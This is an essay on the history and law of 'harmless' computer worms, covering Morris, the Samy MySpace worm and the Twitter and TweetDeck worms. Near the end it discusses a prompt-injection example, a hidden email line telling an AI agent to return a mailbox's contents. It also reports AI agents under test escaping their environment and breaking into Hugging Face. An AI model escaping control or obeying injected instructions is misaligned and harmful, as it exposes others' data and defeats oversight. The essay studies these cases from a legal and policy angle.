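GAO found no lasting damage. The worm did not destroy or alter files, intercept private mail or reveal passwords, and it did not reach classified systems. People lost computing time and the hours they spent on repairs. The worm was therefore harmless in the sense used here, but only barely, because it kept so many people from their work.

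The cost of those hours was even harder to estimate than the number of machines. NASA's Ames Research Center gave GAO an estimate of $72,500 for its own losses, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave one of $100,000, both based mainly on staff time. The Harvard researcher estimated the total for the whole Internet at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low if the two sites' figures are right, because they add up to $172,500.

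A computer security industry association estimated the damage at about $96 million. Even if 6,000 machines were infected, that would be $16,000 per machine. The Cornell commission called the estimate "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". The association's members stood to gain if people thought attacks were expensive, but the commission also had an interest, since a Cornell student had caused the damage. Of all these figures, the two from individual laboratories have the clearest basis, but we can't infer much about the total from them, because a site with thousands of computers would have lost a very different amount from a site with ten.

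### What Morris wanted

A popular explanation, which Toohey repeats, is that Morris wanted to count the computers on the Internet. This fits a piece of the code that was supposed to send a single byte to a particular computer at Berkeley about once in every fifteen infections. Multiplying the number of messages received by fifteen would have given an estimate of how far the worm had spread, and each message would also have revealed where it came from.

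But a programming error stopped the worm from ever sending the byte. Seeley reports that administrators at Berkeley never found a program waiting to receive it, and that the worm had no code to listen for it. Spafford thought Morris might have meant to install a monitoring program there later, or might only have wanted to throw suspicion on Berkeley. The counting story is possible, but this code is weak evidence for it.

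There is much better evidence that Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. It disguised itself as an ordinary command interpreter, scrambled its internal text and regularly changed the number by which the operating system identified it. Spafford concluded that its author had designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop. He thought the release was deliberate, though it may have been premature.

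The overloading was probably an accident. Morris had tried to hide the worm, and a worm that stalls a computer soon attracts attention. He also would have had no reason to make it check for other copies if he had wanted to swamp the machines. Spafford took the overloading as a sign that the author did not understand how the worm would multiply, rather than that he did not care.

The Cornell commission similarly found that Morris probably did not intend to destroy data but probably did intend the worm to spread widely. It found no evidence that he wanted it to multiply uncontrollably, but still accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* summed up the commission's view of the worm as "neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal", though a federal jury later convicted him.

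The commission could not interview the most important witnesses. Morris declined on his lawyer's advice, and the commission could not reach Graham, who had emailed Morris a week before the release to ask for "any news on the brilliant project". It relied on computer files, telephone records, press reports, other universities' analyses and interviews with people at Cornell and Harvard. Nobody at Cornell had known what Morris was working on. The commission could only speculate about his motive, suggesting that the worm was the "unfocused" work of a hacker absorbed in his creation.

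The code doesn't settle the question either, partly because it was badly finished. Spafford found unused routines and calls that could not work, so it is hard to tell Morris's plans from his mistakes. For example, the program that fetched the worm's files had room for twenty but transferred only three. That could be careless programming or a sign that Morris was planning a larger version. Spafford was confident only that the version he studied was benign in intent, and he could not rule out that a later one would have done more.

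## The Samy worm and later pranks on social websites

Seventeen years after the Morris worm, Samy Kamkar, a 19-year-old programmer in Los Angeles, released a worm on the social network MySpace. On 4 October 2005 it spread from profile to profile and reached about a million of them, many more than he says he expected. Like Morris, he had no way to stop his worm once it was out. But every copy was on MySpace's own servers, so the company could remove them all in one night.

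### How a profile could run code

A web page can contain small programs as well as text, usually written in JavaScript, and the visitor's browser runs them. A site that publishes what its users write therefore has to strip out any code they include. If it fails, one user's text runs as code in another user's browser, a flaw called cross-site scripting.

MySpace let people decorate their profiles with their own formatting but tried to filter out JavaScript. Kamkar found a way to write code that the filter missed and some browsers still ran. He explained to Rhysider, host of the podcast Darknet Diaries, that browsers were lenient because their makers wanted pages to work even when a web developer had made a mistake.

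The code could then act as the visitor. When people log in to a site, their browser identifies them with every request it sends there, including requests from code on the page. MySpace's servers treated those requests like the visitor's own, so the code could do almost anything on the site that the visitor could. Grossman (2007) pointed out in *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* that people could not protect themselves by updating their computers, because the flaw was in the website.

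Kamkar began with small jokes on his own page, such as posting a thirteenth photo when MySpace allowed twelve. Next he made each visitor's browser add him as a friend and write "but most of all, samy is my hero" at the bottom of the visitor's profile. Hardly anyone looked at his page, and he recalled in Techopedia's *Samy Kamkar* that after a few nights the code had reached perhaps one person. So he made the code copy itself into the visitor's profile as well. From then on, it could also spread to anyone who viewed that profile while logged in.

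The Samy worm was closer to a virus by Spafford's definitions, since it attached itself to profiles and did nothing until someone opened one, but nearly everyone calls it a worm. *The Cross-site Scripting Virus* (Alcorn, 2005), dated six days before the worm's release, had already warned that cross-site scripting could produce viruses and noted that nobody had yet used it that way.

### One doubling an hour

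Writers Write's *Teen Hacks His Way to MySpace Popularity* (2005) quotes Kamkar's explanation of the worm's growth: if five people view his profile, he gains five friends, and if five people view each of theirs, he gains 25 more. The reproduction number in this example is 5. Kamkar's explanation omits how long each step takes, which is what a defender most needs to know.

Kamkar told Rhysider that the worm was out for about twenty hours. Twenty doublings turn one profile into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so the worm doubled about once an hour. Figures from October 2005 show that the pace was fairly steady. The early figures are Kamkar's, from Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* (2005). The last comes from a BetaNews report that Granneman's *How to get 1 million MySpace friends* reproduces.

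| Hours after release | Friends and friend requests | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (counting his own profile) | |
| 8 | 200 | 63 minutes |
| 13 | About 8,900 | 55 minutes |
| 21½ | 1,000,000 | 75 minutes |

Growth of this kind gives little warning. After eight hours Kamkar had 200 friend requests, which surprised him, but he did not worry until he passed 2,000. A few hours later he had 200,000. He went out for a burrito, and by the time he got home he had a million.

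In later interviews, Kamkar said he woke up to 10,000 new friends. His 2005 figure of 200 is more likely right, because he gave it within weeks of the event and it fits the other figures. If the worm had reached 10,000 profiles in eight hours, it would have been doubling every 36 minutes and would have passed a million around noon. He also told Rhysider that it was spreading to 3,000 people a second near the end. At that rate, it would have added a second million in under six minutes. BetaNews reported 1,000 new requests every few seconds, which is about what hourly doubling would produce.

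Even at the slower pace, the worm reached more victims in a day than the best-known network worms of the period. Grossman compared it with Code Red, which infected about 359,000 computers in its first 24 hours in 2001, and Blaster, which infected 336,000 in 2003. Those worms spread by contacting random addresses, many of which had no computer to infect, and their traffic clogged the network as they grew. Kamkar's worm spread when someone visited an infected page, so it always reached a live browser, and MySpace served 9.5 billion pages in the month before the release.

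Comparing infected profiles with infected computers slightly overstates the Samy worm's power. An infected computer was under the attacker's control for as long as it was running, whereas an infected profile only ran code in a visitor's browser while the page was open. For the same reason, Grossman's estimate of what a malicious author could have done is too high. He multiplied a million browsers by a typical connection speed and got 122 gigabits per second, enough for an enormous attack on other websites, but the million people would not all have had an infected page open at once. His simpler point, that such code can use any function of a website without the user's permission, is more worrying. Kamkar used his worm to praise himself, but it could just as easily have deleted people's profiles.

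### How MySpace stopped it

Kamkar says he expected to gain 50 or 100 new MySpace friends within a month, after which somebody would complain and MySpace would take the code down. Just before he released it, he messaged a friend, who told him not to.

When Kamkar realized what was happening, he sent MySpace an anonymous email. He posed as a puzzled user who had noticed something strange on his profile, then explained in detail how the worm worked and how to fix the flaw. Morris had also resorted to an anonymous warning. Kamkar then deleted the code from his own profile, but thousands of other profiles were already spreading it. Other users could not get rid of it either, because when they removed him from their friends, MySpace sent them back to their own profile page, which ran the code and added him again.

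MySpace took the site offline less than an hour after the count passed a million at 9:30 p.m., according to BetaNews, and removed the worm from every profile. Grossman says MySpace also fixed the flaw during the shutdown. Kamkar saw his own profile disappear, then found another profile down, and finally saw a notice on the front page that the site was closed and the whole team was working on it. The site was back a few hours later.

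MySpace published little about the repair and did not answer Computerworld's questions. Its later statement, which Kaplan reported in *MySpace superworm creator sentenced to probation, community service*, dealt mostly with Kamkar's guilty plea and sentence.

The worm was harmless in the sense used here. MySpace lost an evening's business and Kamkar received hundreds of angry messages, but the worm stole nothing and left behind only what MySpace could remove.

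By then, the worm had infected about 3% of MySpace's 32 million members. Five more doublings would in theory have reached every member by early morning, though growth would have slowed before that as the worm ran out of active users.

### Twitter and TweetDeck

Twitter had a similar outbreak over the Easter weekend of 2009. Twitter's *Wily weekend worms* traces it to four accounts created at about 2 a.m. on Saturday. By 11 a.m., the company's security team had found and secured about 90 infected accounts. A stronger wave that afternoon infected about 100 more, a third followed on Sunday, and a fourth lasted into Monday morning. Twitter deleted almost 10,000 posts that could have spread the worm further, and said the attackers had obtained no passwords or other sensitive information.

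The worm's author was a 17-year-old who ran a rival site, StalkDaily. Scientific American's *Hacker targets Twitter to teach the company a lesson in security* presents the attack as an attempt to show Twitter how vulnerable it was. Nevada Appeal's *Computer worm infects Twitter* reports that the worm's messages urged people to visit StalkDaily, so he also had an obvious commercial motive.

The outbreak affected only about 190 of Twitter's six million accounts, but it lasted two days. On the Monday, Mikko (2009) wrote in *Ongoing Problems at Twitter*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, that the administrators did not seem able to shut the worms down. They were cleaning up accounts quickly enough, but new waves kept coming, presumably because at least one of the flaws was still open.

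The Twitter outbreak of 21 September 2010 began as a demonstration. Hosaka (2010), in *Twitter hack*, traced it to a Japanese hacker who used the name Masato Kinugawa and said he was only trying to help. His account displayed posts that ran code to change colour when somebody moved the mouse over them. Other people soon adapted the trick. The Next Web (2010) reported that code for a worm was circulating on a chat network at 5:24 a.m. California time. Twelve minutes later, a worm was live and reposting itself from the account of anyone whose mouse passed over it.

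A display of coloured text had become a worm in about three hours, which supports the prediction that people will imitate harmless exploits. Most imitators were no more malicious than Kinugawa. The worm's author told the BBC that he had wanted to use the hole without doing real harm, according to eWeek's *Twitter Says Security Flaw Patched*, and Twitter classed the vast majority of the attacks as pranks or promotion. A news report reposted on the security site Vulners estimated that the attacks may have hit more than 500,000 users.

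Twitter's *All about onMouseOver incident* says that the company learned of the problem at 2:54 a.m., about half an hour after it surfaced, and had solved the main part by 7 a.m. Its engineers had found and fixed the same flaw the month before, but an unrelated site update reopened it.

A similar incident occurred on 11 June 2014 in TweetDeck, a Twitter-owned application that heavy users ran to follow many posts at once. A 19-year-old named Florian was trying to put heart symbols in his posts when he noticed that TweetDeck treated some text as code. He announced the flaw in public posts at the same time as he told TweetDeck, which he said did not react. "I didn't know that there is such a big problem," he told Threatpost, a security news site.

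Somebody then wrote a short post that any copy of TweetDeck that displayed it would repost automatically, even if the user didn't move the mouse. Reports of its speed differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *TweetDeck temporarily brought down by XSS hack* gives 38,000 reposts in two minutes, and The Daily Dot gives more than 40,000 in about twenty minutes. Both could be right if most came in an early burst. The post was eventually reposted around 80,000 times, according to The Conversation's *How the love of one teenager brought TweetDeck to its knees*, including by the BBC's account, which had ten million followers.

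TweetDeck's first repair failed. eWeek's *TweetDeck Hit by XSS Vulnerability* reports that its writer saw the self-reposting messages shortly after 11 a.m. Eastern time. At 12:31 p.m. TweetDeck announced a fix and asked users to log out and back in to apply it, but a minute later the attack still worked on the writer's machine. TweetDeck shut down at 12:59 and came back repaired at 1:55.

### Repair by a single owner

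| Outbreak | Reach | Who stopped it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Thousands of computers | Administrators at each site | About two days at most sites, weeks at some |
| Samy worm, 2005 | About a million profiles | MySpace, by closing the site and cleaning every profile | About 22 hours from release |
| Twitter, 2009 | About 190 accounts | Twitter, by securing accounts and deleting posts | About two days, in four waves |
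| Twitter, 2010 | Perhaps 500,000 users | Twitter, by fixing the flaw | About four and a half hours from the first attacks |
| TweetDeck, 2014 | About 80,000 reposts | Twitter, by shutting TweetDeck down | About two hours from the first sightings |

MySpace could stop the worm without persuading or even informing anyone. It could close the only route by which the worm spread, then delete every copy and fix the flaw before reopening. Users had nothing to clean up on their own computers. Nobody could have done this in 1988, because each site had to repair its own machines.

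The site's owner could remove a worm only as quickly as it noticed and understood the problem. If MySpace had acted thirteen hours after the Samy worm's release, it would have had fewer than 9,000 profiles to clean, less than 1% of the eventual number. The delay made little difference because the worm was harmless and the company could remove a million copies in one operation. If each copy had stolen a password, the same delay would have produced more than a hundred times as many victims. Deleting copies also doesn't end an outbreak if the owner leaves a flaw open, as happened at Twitter over two days in 2009.

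Central control also has drawbacks. The Morris worm could infect only certain kinds of machine, whereas a single faulty update to Twitter's website in 2010 exposed visitors whatever computer they used. To stop the Samy worm, MySpace had to shut out all its members, including the 97% who did not have it.

Fixing a flaw on one site does not protect others. Grossman estimated in 2007 that more than 80% of websites had cross-site scripting flaws, which his company sold help with. Such flaws remained common long afterwards. Twitter promised in 2009 to share what it had learned with other web services and to review its own code, but people exploited another flaw of the same kind on Twitter 17 months later.

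Deleting every copy of a worm also can't undo the harm its payload has already done. In December 2006, attackers used infected QuickTime videos and a cross-site scripting flaw in MySpace to spread a worm across profiles. The worm replaced each profile's links with links to a fake login page that collected passwords. InternetNews' *MySpace Hit by QuickTime Worm* reports that MySpace removed all the infected pages and added a filter against JavaScript in profiles. Neither step could take back any passwords that people had already entered.

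## How the law treats the author of a harmless worm

Robert Morris and Samy Kamkar both ended up with criminal records, although neither of their worms stole or destroyed anything. Whether such a worm's author has committed a crime depends on whether prosecutors must prove only that he meant to get into other people's computers, or also that he meant to do harm there. People who write harmless worms usually mean to get in but not to do harm, so most of their cases depend on which rule applies.

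### The law before the worm

Congress passed the first federal computer crime law in 1984 and rewrote it two years later as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. When Morris released his worm in 1988, the Act punished anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damaged information or kept others from using the machine. The victims' losses had to reach $1,000 within a year. Federal interest computers included government and bank computers, as well as computers in different states used in a single offence, so the computers infected by a worm that crossed state lines would qualify.

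A worm could easily cause $1,000 of loss without destroying anything. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court put the estimated cost of dealing with Morris's worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. The Act counted different victims' losses together, so five sites that lost $200 each would have been enough to reach $1,000.

### United States v. Morris

A jury convicted Morris in January 1990. Judge Howard Munson could have sent him to prison for up to five years, but put him on probation for three years, fined him $10,050 and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and pay for his own supervision. Morris appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

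The appeal judges took a fairly kind view of his motives. In their account, he wanted to show how poor network security was, and he designed the worm to use little computer time. He expected people to shut their machines down every week or two, which would have killed the copies before they piled up, but he underestimated how often the worm would come back to the same machine. None of this helped him, because the appeal depended on two points about the wording of the Act.

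The first was the word "intentionally". Morris argued that it applied to the damage as well as the access, so the government had to prove that he had meant to stop people from using their computers. The government argued that it applied only to the access, because a comma separated the two parts of the sentence. The judges did not think the comma settled the matter, so they looked at how Congress had written the law.

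Some of that legislative history favoured Morris. A House committee had called the offence "malicious damage", and a Senate report said it was aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data. But the 1984 law had used "knowingly" twice, before the access and before the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access.

Other parts of the Act still stated a mental requirement twice, and the government argued that this showed Congress repeated the requirement when it wanted to. Morris replied that those parts combined two different requirements, so Congress had to state both. The Second Circuit found his reply plausible, but the reply did not explain why the 1984 law had repeated the same word. The judges concluded that the government had to prove only that Morris meant to get into the computers.

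Congress's stated reason for choosing a stricter word supports their reading. According to the Senate report, Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, such as when somebody stumbles into another person's file. The intent requirement therefore protected people who entered by accident. It did not protect Morris, who entered on purpose, even though he did not intend the damage.

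His second argument was that he was not an outsider. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and therefore to send mail to other machines on the Internet and look up their users with finger. At most, he said, he had exceeded the access he had, which this part of the Act did not cover. The judges answered that permission to use some computers on a network does not extend to the rest. They cited the Senate report's example of a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to get into one at the FBI.

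The judges also found that Morris had not used sendmail or finger "in any way related to their intended function". He had neither sent mail nor looked anyone up, but had used holes in both programs to get into other computers. The worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account, which was hard to describe as exceeding access he already had. The judges conceded that someone else's use of such programs might fall into a "nebulous area". The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

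Under this ruling, an author's harmless purpose could reduce his sentence but could not make him innocent.

### Congress changes its mind

The 1986 Act was easier to apply to worms than to viruses. Morris's worm broke into each machine itself, but someone who hands out infected floppy disks may never connect to a victim's computer, so it is hard to say that he "accessed" it.

Two bills introduced in the House in 1989 tried to deal with this, but neither became law. Representative Wally Herger's Computer Virus Eradication Act would have punished anyone who put harmful commands into a program and passed it on to people who did not know the commands were there. Representative Tom McMillen's Computer Protection Act would have allowed up to 15 years in prison for sabotaging a computer.

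Congress amended the Act in 1994. The new wording dropped the requirement of access and covered anyone who knowingly transmitted "a program, information, code, or command" that did damage without the owner's permission. Causing the damage intentionally was a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, while recklessly ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk of damage was a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year.

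The 1994 wording moved the law partway towards the position that Morris had argued without success. Even the Cornell commission had thought him reckless rather than destructive, so prosecutors would have found it difficult to charge him with more than the misdemeanour under that wording.

In 1996, two years after making this concession, Congress brought back offences that required only the intrusion to be deliberate. An intruder who caused damage recklessly now committed a felony, and one who caused it purely by accident committed a misdemeanour. The Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that hackers would otherwise feel free to break in, knowing that accidental damage was no crime. Later amendments changed the thresholds and penalties but kept the three levels of intentional, reckless and accidental damage.

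The Act now also defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A worm that only slows a computer down can therefore do damage, so many exploits that are harmless in the ordinary sense are still crimes.

### Kamkar's plea in California

Kamkar pleaded guilty in a state court, under a law that legislators had written with worms in mind. In 1989, the year after the Morris worm, California amended its computer crime statute to make it an offence to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer or network (now Penal Code section 502(c)(8)). A contaminant is a set of computer instructions designed to modify, damage, destroy, record or transmit information without the owner's permission. The definition names viruses and worms, and includes self-copying programs that merely "consume computer resources".

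This avoided both arguments in Morris's appeal. Prosecutors have to show that the author knowingly introduced the program, but not that he had no right to use the computer or that he meant to harm it. A first offence that causes no "injury" is only a misdemeanour, but the statute counts any alteration of data, and any loss of access for legitimate users, as injury.

The Samy worm added a line praising its author, Samy Kamkar, to about a million MySpace profiles, and MySpace had to close the site to remove the worm. Prosecutors could therefore treat adding that line as a felony. Kamkar pleaded guilty in Los Angeles in January 2007, so no court had to decide whether the legislature had meant "injury" to cover what the worm did.

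TechSpot's *MySpace speaks about Samy Kamkar's sentencing* quotes the company's statement on the sentence. Kamkar received three years of formal probation and 90 days of community service, and for a time he could use computers and the internet only for work. He also had to pay MySpace restitution. MySpace's statement didn't give the amount, and later accounts disagree about it.

Ninety days of community service at eight hours a day is 720 hours, compared with Morris's 400. The limit on computer use was probably the heavier penalty for a young programmer. Kaplan reported that nobody had disclosed how long the limit would last.

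### The British alternative

Britain had no computer crime law when the Morris worm spread in 1988. Earlier that year the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had cleared two men charged with forgery for getting into Prestel, an early online service, and looking at Prince Philip's mailbox. The judges held that forgery law did not fit what the men had done.

Parliament responded with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which created separate offences for entering a computer and for harming it. Section 1 made it an offence to seek access to a program or data knowing that the access was unauthorized, even if nothing else happened. The maximum sentence was six months. Section 3 made it an offence to modify a computer's contents without permission, if the person intended to impair the computer or its data or to hinder access to them. The maximum sentence was five years. In 2006 Parliament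 extended section 3 to cover recklessness and raised its maximum to ten years.

The table applies each law to a worm like Morris's, assuming that its author meant it to spread but not to overload anything.

| Law | What the author must have intended | What must have happened | Does it cover such a worm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 1986 | To access the computers without permission | Damage or loss of use, costing at least $1,000 | Yes |
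| US felony of 1994 | To cause damage or deny use | Losses of at least $1,000, or interference with medical care | Probably not |
| US misdemeanour of 1994 | To transmit the code, with recklessness about damage | The same | Probably |
| California, section 502(c)(8) | To introduce the contaminant | Nothing more for a misdemeanour, "injury" for a first felony | Yes |
| UK Act of 1990, section 1 | To gain access, knowing it was unauthorized | Nothing more | Yes |
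| UK Act of 1990, section 3 | To modify contents and so impair a computer or hinder access | An unauthorized modification | Probably not |

The British Act of 1990 matched blame to intention more closely than the American Act of 1986 did. A prankster who broke into a computer committed a minor offence, while a saboteur committed a serious one. But an author who had caused enormous disruption could escape the serious charge if he had given no thought to the consequences, until Parliament extended the law to cover recklessness.

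### Research in good faith

These laws make little allowance for someone who breaks into a system to show that it is weak. But in May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn mainly to make that class of device or service safer.

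Morris would have had trouble meeting these conditions. He may have wanted to expose weak security, but he disguised the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility about it. Kamkar was trying to gain friends on MySpace, not to test its security. Even someone who released a worm purely as a warning would struggle to show that they had designed the test to avoid harm, because they couldn't control where the copies went. The policy is much more useful to researchers who probe one system at a time and report what they find.

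The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. Los Angeles prosecutors charged Kamkar under state law, which the policy does not affect, and the owner of a computer can still sue. Britain's Act has no general defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at adding one.

### Is a prompt injection unauthorized access?

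An attacker who uses prompt injection may never log in to anything. Suppose somebody emails a company and hides a line in the message telling the company's AI agent to send back the contents of the mailbox, and the agent does it. The sender was allowed to send an email, as Morris was, and the agent was allowed to read the mailbox.

The reasoning in Morris's case suggests that the sender is still liable. A mail agent exists to handle its owner's mail, and the sender used a weakness in it to reach messages he could not have opened himself. But Sendmail ran Morris's commands because of a loophole its programmers had left by accident, whereas a language model is designed to follow instructions in ordinary language. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that the agent worked as designed and its owner gave it too much freedom. The "nebulous area" the judges described may be quite large for AI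 agents.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because what mattered was whether that part of the computer was open to him, not why he used it. The ruling helps someone who merely persuades a public chatbot to break its maker's rules more than it helps the sender of the email, who never had access to the mailbox.

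Prosecutors might avoid the question of access. The Act also makes it an offence to transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and intentionally cause damage, and a hidden line of English is at least information. That offence would cover an injection that deletes files, but not a self-replicating prompt released as a joke, because its author did not intend any damage. California's contaminant law would fit the joke better if a court accepted that a sentence in English is a set of "computer instructions", though legislators in 1989 were presumably thinking of code.

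This uncertainty matters most to people who test AI systems for a living. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. They repeated the call in a 2025 paper on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that firms could adopt to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized and not take legal action over it.

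A promise of this kind works well for a test of one company's model, but the company can authorize access only to its own systems. An injection that travels from one customer's agent to another's passes through mailboxes and files whose owners have made no such promise, so a tester who wants to study how such prompts spread still needs a closed laboratory or the consent of everyone involved.

### Agents that break in on their own

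The legislators who wrote the worm laws assumed that someone had decided to release the program. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted them to.

That is nearly the reverse of Morris's case. He intended the access but not the damage, and the judges held that intending the access was enough. Here, no human intended the access. The 1986 Senate report said that Congress did not mean to punish careless access, and carelessness is much of what OpenAI's critics accuse it of. Under the federal Act, prosecutors would need to find someone who meant the agents to gain access, or persuade a court to treat the agents' purposes as the company's.

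Two civil suits in California have tried to get round this difficulty. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of violating section 502 of the Penal Code. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access, and that it introduced a "computer contaminant", the offence to which Kamkar pleaded guilty.

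LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. The section bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't simply blame its agents, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its best evidence may be that, according to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July.

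LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, so it also has to show its own injury. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief people about the incident. That injury looks fairly slight compared with the losses of Hugging Face, which had not sued. LASST wants court orders rather than damages. OpenAI told WIRED the suit was "completely without merit".

The state of California followed on 16 November, after an investigation that it had announced in September. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which deals with interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

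1. OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and did not behave predictably.
2. It removed safeguards from the models during testing, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws.
3. It missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. It says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.
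4. It had meanwhile assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

This theory rests on the human decisions to run the tests and to describe them as safe, so nobody needs to have intended the break-in. Bonta put it more bluntly at a press conference: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, The Wall Street Journal).

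The state also doesn't need to show that the attack did much damage. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, which is consistent with Hugging Face's finding only if OpenAI meant its own customers. The state treats the attack mainly as evidence of a continuing danger. It says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents and has stonewalled the investigation.

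California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one, as a violation. The penalties would probably matter less than the court orders the state wants, which would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models and give up any profits from the practices in question.

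In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions.

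The complaint about being singled out has some force as an argument about remedies, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. It is a weaker defence to the accusation itself, because if every major laboratory had already identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

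## Whether a harmless outbreak can be a public service

Robert Morris's lawyers argued at his trial that the court should not punish him, because his worm had done good by exposing security flaws. The jury convicted him anyway, but people have made the same argument for other exploits since. It treats the outbreak as a wake-up call, and it has four premises:

1. The flaw was real.
2. The people who could have fixed it had ignored private warnings.
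3. The demonstration did little harm.
4. It brought repairs that nothing else would have brought.

### The defenders of 1988

Four days after the worm's release, Elias (1988), in *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris*, told a newsgroup of Unix experts that Morris had "done us all a favor". He thought the hole in sendmail, the mail program, was so obvious that other people must have found it and might have been using it since the software came out. He suggested that administrators search their old records for signs of intruders.

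This argument is better than it may look, because a noisy worm can do less harm than an intruder nobody notices. The apparent break-in through a finger program at Santa Cruz six months earlier shows that Elias's worry was reasonable.

David Emberson of Sun Microsystems, which made many of the infected workstations, objected in the same discussion. He said he had known about the sendmail bug for at least four years, because the researcher Matt Bishop had described it in a paper on security holes in Unix. Bishop thought the paper too dangerous to publish and gave copies only to people who could fix some of the problems. Emberson called Bishop's decision an example of the highest professional standards and thought Morris belonged in prison.

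His example backfired when Adam Reed of AT&T replied that a professional keeps working on a problem until it is fixed, and that handing out copies of a paper had fixed nothing. Reed wrote that Morris "did what was necessary to get the problems fixed". George Seibel proposed that every copy of Unix carry a warning not to keep files you cared about on it. Matt Crawford asked how long people at Sun had known about the hole, since the company had kept shipping software that contained it.

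Robert Morgan of Stanford blamed the whole profession for a "conspiracy of silence". He compared people who promoted insecure networks, himself included, to the makers of the Pinto, a car notorious for catching fire in crashes. But he didn't praise Morris, and he thought neither fixing sendmail nor jailing its attacker would solve the problem.

### Had anyone sent a warning?

Nobody disputed that the flaws were real, though Seibel had to withdraw his claim that the sendmail hole let an intruder do whatever they wanted. The premise that warnings were ignored is much weaker, because Emberson's story was probably wrong.

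*RISKS DIGEST 7.69* (Neumann, 1988) published Bishop's explanation of the sendmail flaw the day after the worm's release. Bishop was still working it out, which is odd if he had documented the flaw four years earlier. He wrote "as near as I can figure" and mentioned that he had no access to the program's source code. According to *sendmail -C* (Spafford, 1997), Bishop had documented a different sendmail flaw in about 1984, and a new version fixed it in August of that year. Emberson may have confused the two. If he did, the defenders were angry about a warning of a flaw that had been fixed long before.

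Other people close to the software had not heard of the flaws. Chris Torek, who had helped analyze the worm at Berkeley, was tired of reading that the flaws were well known. He insisted in *Unix System Security* (Torek, 1990) that nobody had ever reported the finger bug or the sendmail bug to the people responsible for the programs. *Questions about UNIX viruses* (Chambers, 1991) quotes Bill Nowicki, Sun's sendmail engineer at the time, as saying "it was news to me".

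Torek overstated his claim about the finger bug, since an administrator at Santa Cruz had written to Berkeley about it. Some people also knew about the sendmail bug, including Paul Vixie of Digital Equipment, who had known for a long time. He had assumed that everyone knew, and that the Internet was "just a darned polite place".

So the problem was mostly that people who knew about the flaws had not told anyone who could fix them. According to Spafford (1990), in *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?*, Morris himself had found and disclosed a bug in the file transfer program ftp a month before the worm, and an official fix was out within weeks. Spafford concluded that people would have listened to Morris about the other flaws too.

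According to Meredith, the Cornell commission thought it hard to blame Morris for keeping quiet about the Unix flaws he found. It concluded that universities and manufacturers were ambivalent about reporting such flaws, since a report might also alert attackers. Morris had worked with "no clear ground rules" and little guidance from his teachers, and saying nothing may have seemed to him the most responsible course. That excuses his silence, but it doesn't help to justify the worm.

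### The price of a harmless demonstration

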